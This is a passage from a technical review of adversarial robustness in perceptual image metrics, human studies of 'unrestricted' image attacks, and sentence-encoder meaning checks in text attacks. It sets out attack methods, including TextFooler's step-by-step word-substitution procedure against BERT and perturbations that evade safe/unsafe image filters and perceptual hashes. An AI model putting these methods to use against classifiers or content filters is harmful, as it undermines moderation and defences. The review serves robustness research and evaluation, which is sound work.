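Kettunen and colleagues investigated why LPIPS is so easy to attack by measuring how quickly its squared distance grows for tiny changes in different directions in pixel space. It grew about 112 million times as fast in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one. An attacker can therefore make large changes along the insensitive directions without exceeding the bound, and the PPGD attack tends to use these directions.

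E-LPIPS makes LPIPS harder to attack by applying the same random combination of transformations to both images, computing LPIPS, and averaging the results over many combinations. The transformations include shifts of a few pixels, flips, swapped colour channels, dimming and downscaling. A perturbation that depends on the exact position and colour of each pixel is unlikely to keep its effect under all of them. E-LPIPS also compares more of the network's layers, switches off a random 1% of activations, and replaces max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so an attacker can alter the other values without affecting later layers.

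With these changes, the ratio between the most and least sensitive directions fell to about 25,600. The attack that made different images count as close moved them only 3 times as far as the noisy copies, compared with 16 times for LPIPS. In the other direction, an attack using a tiny pixel change could still raise the distance to 0.63 times the average between different photographs, down from 3.1. Forced-choice accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 68.7% for LPIPS on the same network and 73.9% for people predicting one another's choices. The main drawback is that a precise distance takes 300 or more evaluations.

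The attacks on E-LPIPS accounted for its randomness by following gradients through the random transformations, a technique that had already broken similar defences for classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that a metric is harder to fool than a classifier because the attacker has to control all of the network's activations rather than just change its output. They do not claim a theoretical guarantee.

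Later evidence on E-LPIPS is mixed. The warped images that Ghildyal and Liu made to fool LPIPS reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct choices, but only 6% of those made by ordinary LPIPS with VGG. When they transferred small pixel changes on larger images, E-LPIPS did better, with 1.4% of its correct choices reversed compared with 11.4% for LPIPS. E-LPIPS may have done worse on the warps because its random transformations move or flip the whole image and do not bend it locally.

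### Adversarial training

A metric can also be trained on attacked images. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) retrained the LPIPS weights on the human choices in BAPPS while an attack altered one of the two distorted versions at every step. They then tested both metrics with attacks that changed one version by up to 8 brightness steps per pixel. Average accuracy over the dataset's six kinds of distortion fell from 69.8% to 59.9% for LPIPS and from 69.2% to 62.4% for R-LPIPS, so the training reduced the drop from about ten percentage points to seven.

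A stronger attack removed most of R-LPIPS's remaining accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) altered the reference image instead, halved the limit on pixel changes, and ran a more powerful search for 100 steps. R-LPIPS then made the right choice in 7.0% of BAPPS trials. Accuracy can fall below 50% because the attack pushes the metric towards the wrong answer.

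In 2026, Gushchin and colleagues repeated this style of training but measured success by the rank correlation between a metric's scores and human quality ratings, which is 1 when the two put the images in the same order. Under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, the correlation fell from 0.893 to 0.239 for ordinary LPIPS and from 0.858 to 0.266 for the retrained version, so retraining hardly helped.

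Gushchin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training target. The noise that an attack adds to an image doesn't change its correct class label, but it does make the image slightly worse, so the old quality rating is no longer quite right. They therefore left some images in each training batch unaltered and trained the metric to rank the attacked images correctly relative to them. This raised the correlation under AutoAttack to 0.532 for LPIPS and 0.597 for BiRQA, their own metric. They also prove a bound on the metric's largest error, but the proof assumes that the ranking errors on the attacked images are small, so it gives no guarantee against attacks not used in training.

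A classifier's published robustness can depend on whether the attack is constrained by LPIPS or by its hardened version, R-LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues reran the Lagrangian attack of Laidlaw and colleagues on a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS as the constraint. At the same bound of 0.5, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 9.8% with LPIPS and 0.2% with R-LPIPS. They conclude that R-LPIPS leads to stronger attacks and, judging from example images, call the changes invisible. But R-LPIPS is less sensitive to small pixel changes, so a distance of 0.5 may allow larger changes than it does under LPIPS. Without human judgements at both bounds, we can't easily tell how much of the drop came from better attacks and how much from a looser limit. The nine quality measures in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* include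 ordinary LPIPS but not R-LPIPS, which the paper mentions.

### A metric with a certificate

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to new attacks. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduces a metric whose judgments provably withstand any change below a certain size. The metric is based on DreamSim, which runs an image through three large networks, joins the outputs into one vector, and compares two images by the angle between their vectors. DreamSim's developers tuned it on NIGHTS, a forced-choice dataset of visibly different images in which people weigh features such as pose, colour, shape and the number of objects.

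DreamSim agreed with people in 96.2% of trials on unaltered images. Agreement fell to 46.3% when an attack changed the reference image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 0.9% at a distance of 2. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, a distance of 2 changes each colour value by little more than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

The certificate rests on a limit on how fast the features can change. Let f(x) be the feature vector of image x, scaled to length one, and let the distance between two images be

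d(x, y) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩.

Suppose that the features never move further than the pixels do, so that ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ for every change δ. Then

|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| = |⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(y)⟩| ≤ ‖δ‖,

because f(y) has length one. Altering one image can therefore change its distance from another by no more than the size of the alteration.

Suppose the reference is at distance 0.30 from version A and 0.50 from version B, which gives a margin of 0.20 in favour of A. An attacker who alters only A or only B cannot flip the verdict with a change smaller than 0.20. Altering the reference can move both distances, one up and the other down, so this argument guarantees the verdict only for changes below 0.10. Ghazanfari and colleagues improve on this guarantee by noting that both distances depend on the same altered vector. A change δ to the reference can therefore shrink the margin by at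 most ‖δ‖ · ‖f(A) − f(B)‖, where f(A) and f(B) are the feature vectors of A and B. If those vectors are 0.8 apart, the verdict is safe for changes below 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.25.

Most networks do not meet the condition on f, so LipSim uses layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. It was trained first to reproduce DreamSim's vectors and then on the human choices, with a penalty for small margins. A heavier penalty gives stronger guarantees but lowers accuracy. The version with the heavier penalty made the right choice in 82.9% of trials. Its choice was right and guaranteed to stay right in 66.4% of trials for changes up to 0.14, and in 23.5% for changes up to 0.42.

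These are very small changes. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels across, a change of size 0.42 alters each value by about a quarter of one brightness step, roughly the error from rounding to a whole step. LipSim is more robust in practice than the proof guarantees. In experiments by Ghazanfari and colleagues, it still chose correctly in 61.8% of trials under an attack of size 3.

### Robust CLIP encoders

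Croce and colleagues instead hardened the network before using it as a metric. They took the image encoder from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions, and trained it on attacked photographs, with changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel. One version was trained to keep the features of the attacked image close to the original features, and the other to match the attacked image to the right text label. Neither used human judgements of similarity. The table gives accuracy on NIGHTS, in per cent, for the second version and several other metrics, with the attacks altering the reference image.

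| Metric | Unaltered | Largest pixel change of 4 steps | Straight-line distance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.2% to 92.3%, although it usually lowers it. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry no meaning for people. Running the attack for longer did not reduce robust accuracy much, and an attack without gradients was no more effective. LipSim's 53.1% is lower than the 61.8% in its own paper, possibly because the two tests used different versions of the model.

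The robust encoders in the main comparison do much worse on BAPPS than on NIGHTS, where everyone can see that the pictures differ. On BAPPS, they made the right choice in 74% to 75% of unaltered trials, but in only 19% to 30% after an attack of 4 brightness steps. BAPPS is harder in some ways because its versions are often so similar that people disagree about them. It also comes closer to testing whether a change is visible, since its versions are distortions of the same small image.

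That makes them better suited to recognising content than to setting an imperceptibility bound. Croce and colleagues tested this by giving each picture the label of its nearest match in a set of safe and unsafe images. They then altered unsafe pictures by up to 8 brightness steps per pixel to make them resemble safe ones. The share classed as unsafe fell from 95.6% to 5.4% with DreamSim, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with a robust CLIP encoder.

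### Pixel norms as the yardstick again

R-LPIPS and robust CLIP were trained on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, and LipSim's proof uses straight-line (Euclidean) pixel distance. People will rarely notice if every pixel changes by only a few brightness steps, so a metric that changes its verdict in response has made a real mistake. Measuring robustness this way is therefore less circular than it may seem.

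Tests and proofs of this kind still leave out changes that are barely visible but have a large norm, such as shifting black and white stripes by one pixel. On an image 224 pixels across, that shift has a Euclidean norm of about 388, while LipSim's published certificates only cover changes up to 0.42. The certificates also do not cover small shifts, warps or lighting changes in ordinary photographs.

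The certificate also does not ensure that the metric registers a visible change. A metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy LipSim's condition. LipSim avoids this only because it also learned from DreamSim and from human choices. There is less evidence on visible changes that a hardened metric might miss. Some comes from the attack by Kettunen and colleagues. Croce and colleagues also tested this by adjusting a grey image until its features resembled those of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result was noise that the metric still rated as similar to the photograph, whereas robust CLIP produced a picture with recognisably the same content. This is encouraging, but it rests on example pictures and not on a measured error rate.

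Work from 2026 on perceptual hashes has the same limit. A perceptual hash is a short code that platforms compare to recognise copies of a known image, such as re-uploads of banned material. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) protect learned hashes by comparing many noisy copies of the two images and taking the majority result. They also add a small protective perturbation to the original before it is published. Across eight hashes, white-box attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded 11.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% without the defence. The certificate covers changes of up to about 0.3 in straight-line distance. It does not cover cropping, rotation or colour changes, which Sun and colleagues tested separately. Some of the hashes became less reliable on these ordinary edits as they became more robust to attack.

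## A test of image judges against 346 people

Some image attacks set no limit on how much pixel values may change. They recolour a wall or redraw a background, and their developers call the result imperceptible because it is supposed to look like an ordinary photograph. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on these "unrestricted" attacks don't measure image quality, and that others rely only on automated scores. They ran six of the attacks and asked 346 people to rate the images.

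### The attacks and the ratings

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts an image's hue and saturation but not its brightness. cAdv recolours selected regions with a colourisation network, and NCF (Natural Color Fool) gives each part of the picture colours from a realistic range. The other three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffAttack adjusts the model's internal representation of the photograph. AdvPP samples images that are likely to fool the classifier while staying close to the original's content, and ACA searches among the images the model can produce.

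The researchers ran each attack on the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs to try to make a classifier mislabel them. They had chosen photographs that showed a single ImageNet object and no signs of editing, and that the classifier labelled correctly with high confidence. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, adversarially trained against changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel.

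Each participant saw 50 untouched photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, one at a time, and rated each from -2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants took 6.8 seconds per image on average. The images were chosen at random, so participants did not necessarily see both versions of any photograph.

To take part, people had to pass a colour vision test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The main task contained six attention checks, of which three were grossly distorted photographs and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more. For the SemAdv experiment, they invited 128 people and kept 74. Of the others, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the pairs, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 left early or had technical problems.

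Such strict screening might have selected unusually observant people. Fazlija and colleagues checked this in the cAdv experiment by adding seven people who had got only four pairs right. The average rating of the altered images barely changed, from -1.67 to -1.65.

### Testing whether two averages are close enough

Let D be the average rating of the real photographs minus the average rating of the altered images. The usual significance test assumes that D is zero and checks whether the data make that implausible. If they don't, D may be close to zero, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. If a non-significant result counted as proof of sameness, researchers could get an attack classed as imperceptible by asking very few people.

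An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two averages differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 rating points. Averages within that margin count as practically the same. One one-sided test checks whether the data reject the assumption that D is below -0.2, and another checks whether they reject the assumption that D is above 0.2. The images pass only if both assumptions are rejected at the 5% level, which is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval for D lying between -0.2 and 0.2.

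Suppose a study estimates D at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. The 90% interval runs from about -0.06 to 0.26. It includes zero, so the study has found no significant difference, but it also extends past 0.2, so the study has not shown equivalence. Now suppose a larger study gets the same estimate with a standard error of 0.04. The interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. The images pass even though the difference is statistically significant, because the difference is small enough not to matter.

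The result depends on the margin, which Fazlija and colleagues based on the first three experiments. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each experiment and looked at how much the groups' average rating of the real photographs varied. In the SemAdv experiment, the group averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall average of 0.92. A margin of 0.2 therefore roughly covers the random variation between groups, but it doesn't establish how much suspicion an attacker could raise without failing. Someone who only needs to get past a casual viewer could argue for a wider margin.

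### All six attacks failed

The choice of margin turned out not to matter much, because every attack missed it by a long way.

| Attack | Classifier fooled | Average rating, real | Average rating, altered | Gap (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | -0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | -1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | -1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | -1.39 | 2.39 |
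| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | -1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | -1.69 | 2.72 |

For all six attacks, the equivalence test against a gap above 0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000. A one-sided p-value that close to 1 means the reverse test, against a gap below 0.2, would give a p-value close to zero. This is much stronger evidence that people saw a difference than a failed equivalence test alone, since a small study could fail for lack of data.

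Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which searches for the smallest change that fools a group of other classifiers. Only 108 of its 2,966 images also fooled the hardened classifier. Fifty people rated those images, and the gap was 1.01, still about five times the margin.

Newer and more complex attacks were not always harder to spot. SemAdv is the simplest of the six, but only AdvPP's altered images got a higher average rating. ACA does slightly better than SemAdv on the gap between ratings of real and altered images, because the participants who saw ACA's images also rated the real photographs lower. Participants in the AdvPP experiment did the same, and people in both experiments spent more than 8 seconds on each image, compared with about 6 in the others. Less obvious alterations apparently made people more suspicious of real photographs, so average ratings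 from different experiments aren't strictly comparable.

### Automated judges beside the people

Fazlija and colleagues scored the same images with eight standard measures. Seven compare an attack's whole set of images with the set of real photographs, using features from the DINOv2 network. The eighth, TOPIQ, compares each altered image with its original. For each measure, the best of the six attacks received five points and the worst received none, so the highest possible total was 40. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, to rate every image on the participants' scale. The last column of the table gives the share of altered images that GPT-4o rated below zero.

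| Attack | Gap in people's ratings | Points from eight measures | GPT-4o's average rating | Caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 17 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 11 | -0.63 | 61% |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 21 | -0.91 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 21 | -1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 19 | -1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | 2.72 | 31 | -1.50 | 95% |

NCF ranked first on the eight measures by ten points, although people found its images the most obviously altered. AdvPP and ACA, the two attacks with the smallest gaps in people's ratings, ranked last.

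The size of the image sets may explain part of this. Each attack's set contains only the images that fooled the classifier, so NCF had about 2,700 images and AdvPP had 241. Estimates of the distance between two sets tend to be too high when one of them is small, and a small set also covers less of the variety in the real photographs. The Fréchet distance, the calculation used in FID, was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP. An attack might therefore get a better score by fooling the classifier more often, even if its individual images look worse.

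Measures that score images one by one don't have this problem. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them, including LPIPS and SSIM, with the average human rating of each altered image. TOPIQ did best overall. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between -0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. The pixel-based PSNR did best on NCF, with a correlation of 0.15. LPIPS was not the best measure for any attack, although it correlated highly with people's average answers in the crowd study by Laidlaw and colleagues.

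The low correlations are partly due to noise in the human ratings. Each DiffAttack or ACA image had only about two ratings on average, which limits how high any correlation can be. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ still reached only 0.10. Another factor is that the metrics compared each image with its original, which the participants may never have seen.

### GPT-4o as a first screen

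GPT-4o's prompt closely followed the participants' instructions. The model saw one image per request and returned only a number. Rating all 2,966 images that an attack could produce would have cost about $5, compared with about £215 for one human study.

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs. For four of the attacks, it gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the altered images. It ranked the attacks fairly well. The three attacks whose images it rated as most real also had the smallest gaps in people's ratings, in the same order.

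GPT-4o was less reliable at judging individual images, and its errors were concentrated in the attacks that people also found hardest to spot. It gave AdvPP images an average rating of +0.50, while people gave them -0.52. It caught only 29% of these images, even though AdvPP tends to sharpen edges slightly and the prompt listed unusually sharp edges as a sign of editing. A developer who accepted every image that GPT-4o did not rate as modified would therefore have kept the other 71%. We can't tell how many of those would be false successes without knowing the share of AdvPP images that people rejected, but people's negative average suggests many would be.

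Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary screen, which seems right. If it flags most of an attack's images, people will probably notice the changes too, and there may be no need to pay for a study. If it passes them, the developer still has to test the images on people. Even this limited use assumes that nobody has optimised the images to fool GPT-4o, which none of the six attacks tried to do.

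### Vision models in 2026

Models newer than GPT-4o (2024) are still uneven at noticing small changes in 2026 benchmarks, though they are better at many visual tasks. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) is the benchmark closest to this task. The model sees two similar images and must choose between the true difference, two plausible but wrong differences, and "no difference". Three small open models chose correctly in 52.5% to 70.6% of cases when the content had changed, but in only 8.7% to 33.3% when the noise or texture had changed. Guessing would give 25%. The three models tended to answer "no difference", and a judge that made this error would wrongly count a visible perturbation as a success. Several commercial models did much better, but Grok 4.3 also had trouble with noise and texture.

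*OddGridBench* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on finding the one item in a grid that differs from the rest. Accuracy rose gradually as the difference went from imperceptible to obvious. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that some models built to rate image quality named the type of distortion correctly only 9.05% of the time. A model can therefore rate an image's quality without recognising what is wrong with it.

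*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models more broadly, on 544 questions that people find easy. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. An AI model that sorted the mistakes classified 73% of wrong answers across all the models as errors of visual perception, and a second AI model put the share at 72%. These shares are not error rates for vision in general, because 58% of the questions included an image and the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model got wrong. The most common visual mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models spot alterations.

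Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four related questions correctly on four tries each. More reasoning raised this figure for Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. More reasoning may therefore do little to help a judge detect a faint change.

Showing a model two images side by side can also introduce errors. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five models as judges of how well an image had been edited. Swapping the order of the two candidate images reversed up to 60.9% of the models' choices.

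These benchmarks don't repeat the comparison that Fazlija and colleagues made with GPT-4o. That team has published its images and human ratings, so repeating the comparison with a current model should take little work.

### What the participants were not asked

Participants saw single images, so the study measures whether an image looks altered, not whether it differs visibly from the original. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. ACA had the second-smallest gap, but it would probably have done much worse in a side-by-side test.

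The participants also weren't asked what the images showed, so the study didn't test whether the altered images kept their labels. ACA often draws the main object abstractly, and 53% of its rated images also fooled all four other classifiers the researchers tried. Some of those "errors" may be reasonable responses to images in which the object is no longer clear.

The hardened classifier probably also made the attacks more visible, because it resists small pixel changes and so an attack has to make larger ones. The colour changes from NCF and cAdv were stronger than in the sample images of their original papers. Fazlija and colleagues attribute this either to the classifier or to the original papers showing flattering samples. The study therefore refutes the claim of imperceptibility for attacks on a hardened classifier, but the same attacks might need less visible changes to fool an ordinary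 one.

The researchers tested the finished images on four ordinary classifiers and found almost no correlation between how visible an image's changes were and how many classifiers it fooled. They take this as evidence that the results aren't specific to the hardened classifier. But the attacks had made these images to fool that classifier, so the test can't show how subtle the attacks' changes would be against a weaker one.

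Finally, the participants knew they were looking for edited images, and the instructions gave examples of what to look for. This made them warier than someone scrolling past a photograph. They rated the real photographs 0.87 on average, when the correct rating was +2.

### How fixed is the human standard?

The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that people can notice. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) gives a common approximation, JND(X) = kX + c, where X is the strength of the original signal and k and c are constants for the type of stimulus. The stronger the signal, the larger a change has to be before people notice it. The threshold also holds only for a given viewing condition, so a claim that a change is imperceptible is incomplete unless it names the condition.

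Viewing time is one such condition. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people images for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, each followed by a series of high-contrast patterns. The participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some images had been altered to make neural networks choose the wrong class, with pixels changed by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is enough to notice on a screen. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered images than on clean ones.

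Any added noise might have that effect, so the researchers also tried turning each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This kept the amount of noise the same but broke its match with the picture. Of the 35 people, 22 were more accurate with the upside-down version. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, if the attack had altered a picture of an aeroplane so that a network would see a dog, people choosing between "cat" and "dog" chose "dog" more often than chance.

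Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still recognised the right class. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit and found a small effect. People made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of those with the flipped perturbation. The researchers caution that the perturbation may simply have hidden useful parts of the picture.

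How often people agree with a network also depends on the question and the available answers. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate the labels networks gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of that agreement to the limited choice of answers and to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance in its experiments that controlled for these and other details of the design.

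In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat. An attack had pushed one version towards that class and the other towards a different class. With changes of at most 2 brightness steps per pixel, people chose the version pushed towards the named class 52% of the time. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time.

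The effect on people is tiny, but with almost 400 participants it was statistically reliable. A change of 2 steps is half the limit that the hardened classifier in the SCOOTER study was trained to withstand. So a perturbation that people could easily dismiss as noise can still slightly influence their answers. This doesn't mean the picture's label has changed, since people made few mistakes when naming single images, even with perturbations of 16 steps.

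## Sentence encoders as judges of meaning in text attacks

Anyone who compares two versions of a text can find a changed word, whereas a small change to a pixel can escape notice. Attacks on text classifiers are therefore usually designed to preserve meaning, and many check this with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. If the vectors of the original and altered texts are close together, the attack counts the meaning as preserved. The main human checks of this method date from 2019 to 2023 and concern older classifiers such as BERT, a language model from 2018.

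### How a word-substitution attack works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later studies have often used as a standard attack. The attacker can submit texts to a classifier and see its labels and confidence scores, but not its internal weights. Starting from a text that the classifier labels correctly, the attack goes as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the classifier's confidence in the right label falls. Rank the words by this fall, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
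2. Take the highest-ranked word and list up to 50 possible synonyms. These are the words whose own vectors are closest to it, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Encode the old and new texts with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), and discard the candidate unless their similarity is above a threshold ε.
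5. If any surviving candidate changes the label, use the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, use the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and move on to the next word.

The similarity in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an original text S and an altered text S\*, with vectors e(S) and e(S\*), it is

Sim(S, S\*) = e(S) · e(S\*) / (‖e(S)‖ ‖e(S\*)‖).

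The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This number has no natural unit, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular change in meaning. The threshold determines whether a substitution is accepted or rejected. A higher threshold blocks more bad substitutions but also more good ones, and only human judgements can show where to set it.

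Jin and colleagues say step 4 compares each new version with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the previous version. Under the pseudocode, a series of small changes could each pass the check and still add up to a large difference from the original.

TextFooler's USE check on meaning evidently stopped only a few attacks. On MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with the check and to 6.2% without it. On IMDB, which has longer film reviews, accuracy under attack was 13.6% with the check and 11.2% without it.

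### How opposite sentences get similar vectors

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) gives the example "This movie is so good". The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) scores the sentence's similarity to the original at 0.90 when "bad" replaces "good" and 0.89 when "tasty" does. With a threshold of 0.85, an attack could use either word, and no threshold would accept "tasty" but reject "bad". If the classifier switches from positive to negative when "good" becomes "bad", the change would be counted as a successful attack even though the classifier is correct.

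In a simplified case, suppose two sentence vectors have the same length and are identical except for one part, which points in opposite directions. If that part makes up a share q of the squared length, the cosine is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. Two sentences can therefore be complete opposites in one respect and still score 0.90, if the part of the vector that represents it makes up 5% of the squared length.

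Herel and colleagues trace the problem to how the encoders learn. USE learned partly by predicting a sentence from its neighbours, and BERT partly by filling in missing words. Opposites tend to occur in the same contexts, so this kind of training gives them similar vectors. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "the food was", which "good" and "bad" complete equally well. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper". BERT also supplies the word vectors for BERTScore, another common check, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities.

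TextFooler chooses replacement words using word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push opposites apart. This should rule out many obvious reversals, such as "bad" for "good", but subtler ones still get through. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) list a film review in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* in which TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". BERT's label changed from negative to positive, which is a defensible reading of the new text.

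Longer texts make the check weaker still, because one word has less effect on the vector. Yang and colleagues also used USE to keep the changes in their own attack imperceptible. In a news item of about 40 words, they found two substitutions that fooled the classifier. One introduced "AFP", the name of a news agency, and gave a similarity of 0.9724. The attack used the other, which replaced "New York" with "Empire State", because its similarity was higher, at 0.9877.

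In regressions by Jin and colleagues, the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in USE similarity on classification tasks and 97% on tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. They conclude that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. But this result also suggests that USE similarity mostly reflected how many words had changed rather than how the meaning had changed.

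### Two surveys of the same attack

Jin and colleagues also had two university-educated native English speakers judge their altered texts, using 100 film reviews from MR and 100 sentences from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. The judges marked each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 for MR and 0.86 for SNLI, and Jin and colleagues concluded that people see little difference between the versions.

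A year later, Morris and colleagues surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average of at least 4, which means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, a 2018 attack that also swaps synonyms, averaged 2.70.

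A rating of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to (3.28 − 1)/4 = 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. For MR, the only dataset in both surveys, TextFooler's rating was 3.37, or 0.59 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.91 in the original paper.

Part of the gap probably comes from the question raters are asked. A person could reasonably call "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" similar, since they share four of their five words and concern the same thing, even though the change does not preserve the meaning. Morris and colleagues warn that Mechanical Turk's ready-made questionnaire asks about similarity, which favours attacks that change only a few words.

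The three-point scale also has no suitable option for someone who thinks an altered review means roughly the same as the original, with some loss. If they choose "similar", the text gets full marks. On the five-point scale, the same person might choose "agree", which is worth 0.75 after conversion. An average on the three-point scale doesn't show how many texts failed. A score of 0.91 could mean that 9 texts in 100 were dissimilar, or that 18 were ambiguous and none were dissimilar.

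Wording and scoring may not explain the whole difference. The first survey used film reviews altered to fool an older type of network, and the second used reviews altered to fool BERT, for which TextFooler had to change slightly more words (16.7% compared with 14.9%). The surveys also used different judges, and the Mechanical Turk workers often disagreed with each other. On average, only about five of the ten people who rated a pair chose the most common answer. Nobody asked the same people both questions about the same texts.

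Herel and colleagues later asked five people whether pairs of texts had "similar meaning", on a four-point scale with no neutral option. Their results imply that the five accepted only 43% of TextFooler's successful attacks on film reviews. So asking whether meanings are "similar" doesn't guarantee a high score when people can't give a neutral answer.

### Attack success at stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that people would accept. They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words' vectors. Next, they generated texts at five sentence-level thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, using an encoder based on BERT in place of USE. Workers agreed on average that the texts generated at 0.98 preserved meaning. A grammar checker also rejected substitutions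 that introduced errors.

The table shows how often TextFooler's search fooled BERT under the original and stricter settings, along with average human ratings for meaning, where available. MNLI is a more varied dataset of sentence pairs than SNLI.

| Dataset | Success, original | Success, stricter | Rating, original | Rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
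| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The attacks' success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Morris and colleagues conclude that language classifiers are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, so loose constraints caused much of the fragility reported earlier.

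Most of the drop evidently came from the limit on word vectors, which had been adjusted to separate words with opposite meanings. When the researchers removed only that limit, the attack's success rate on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence encoder raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

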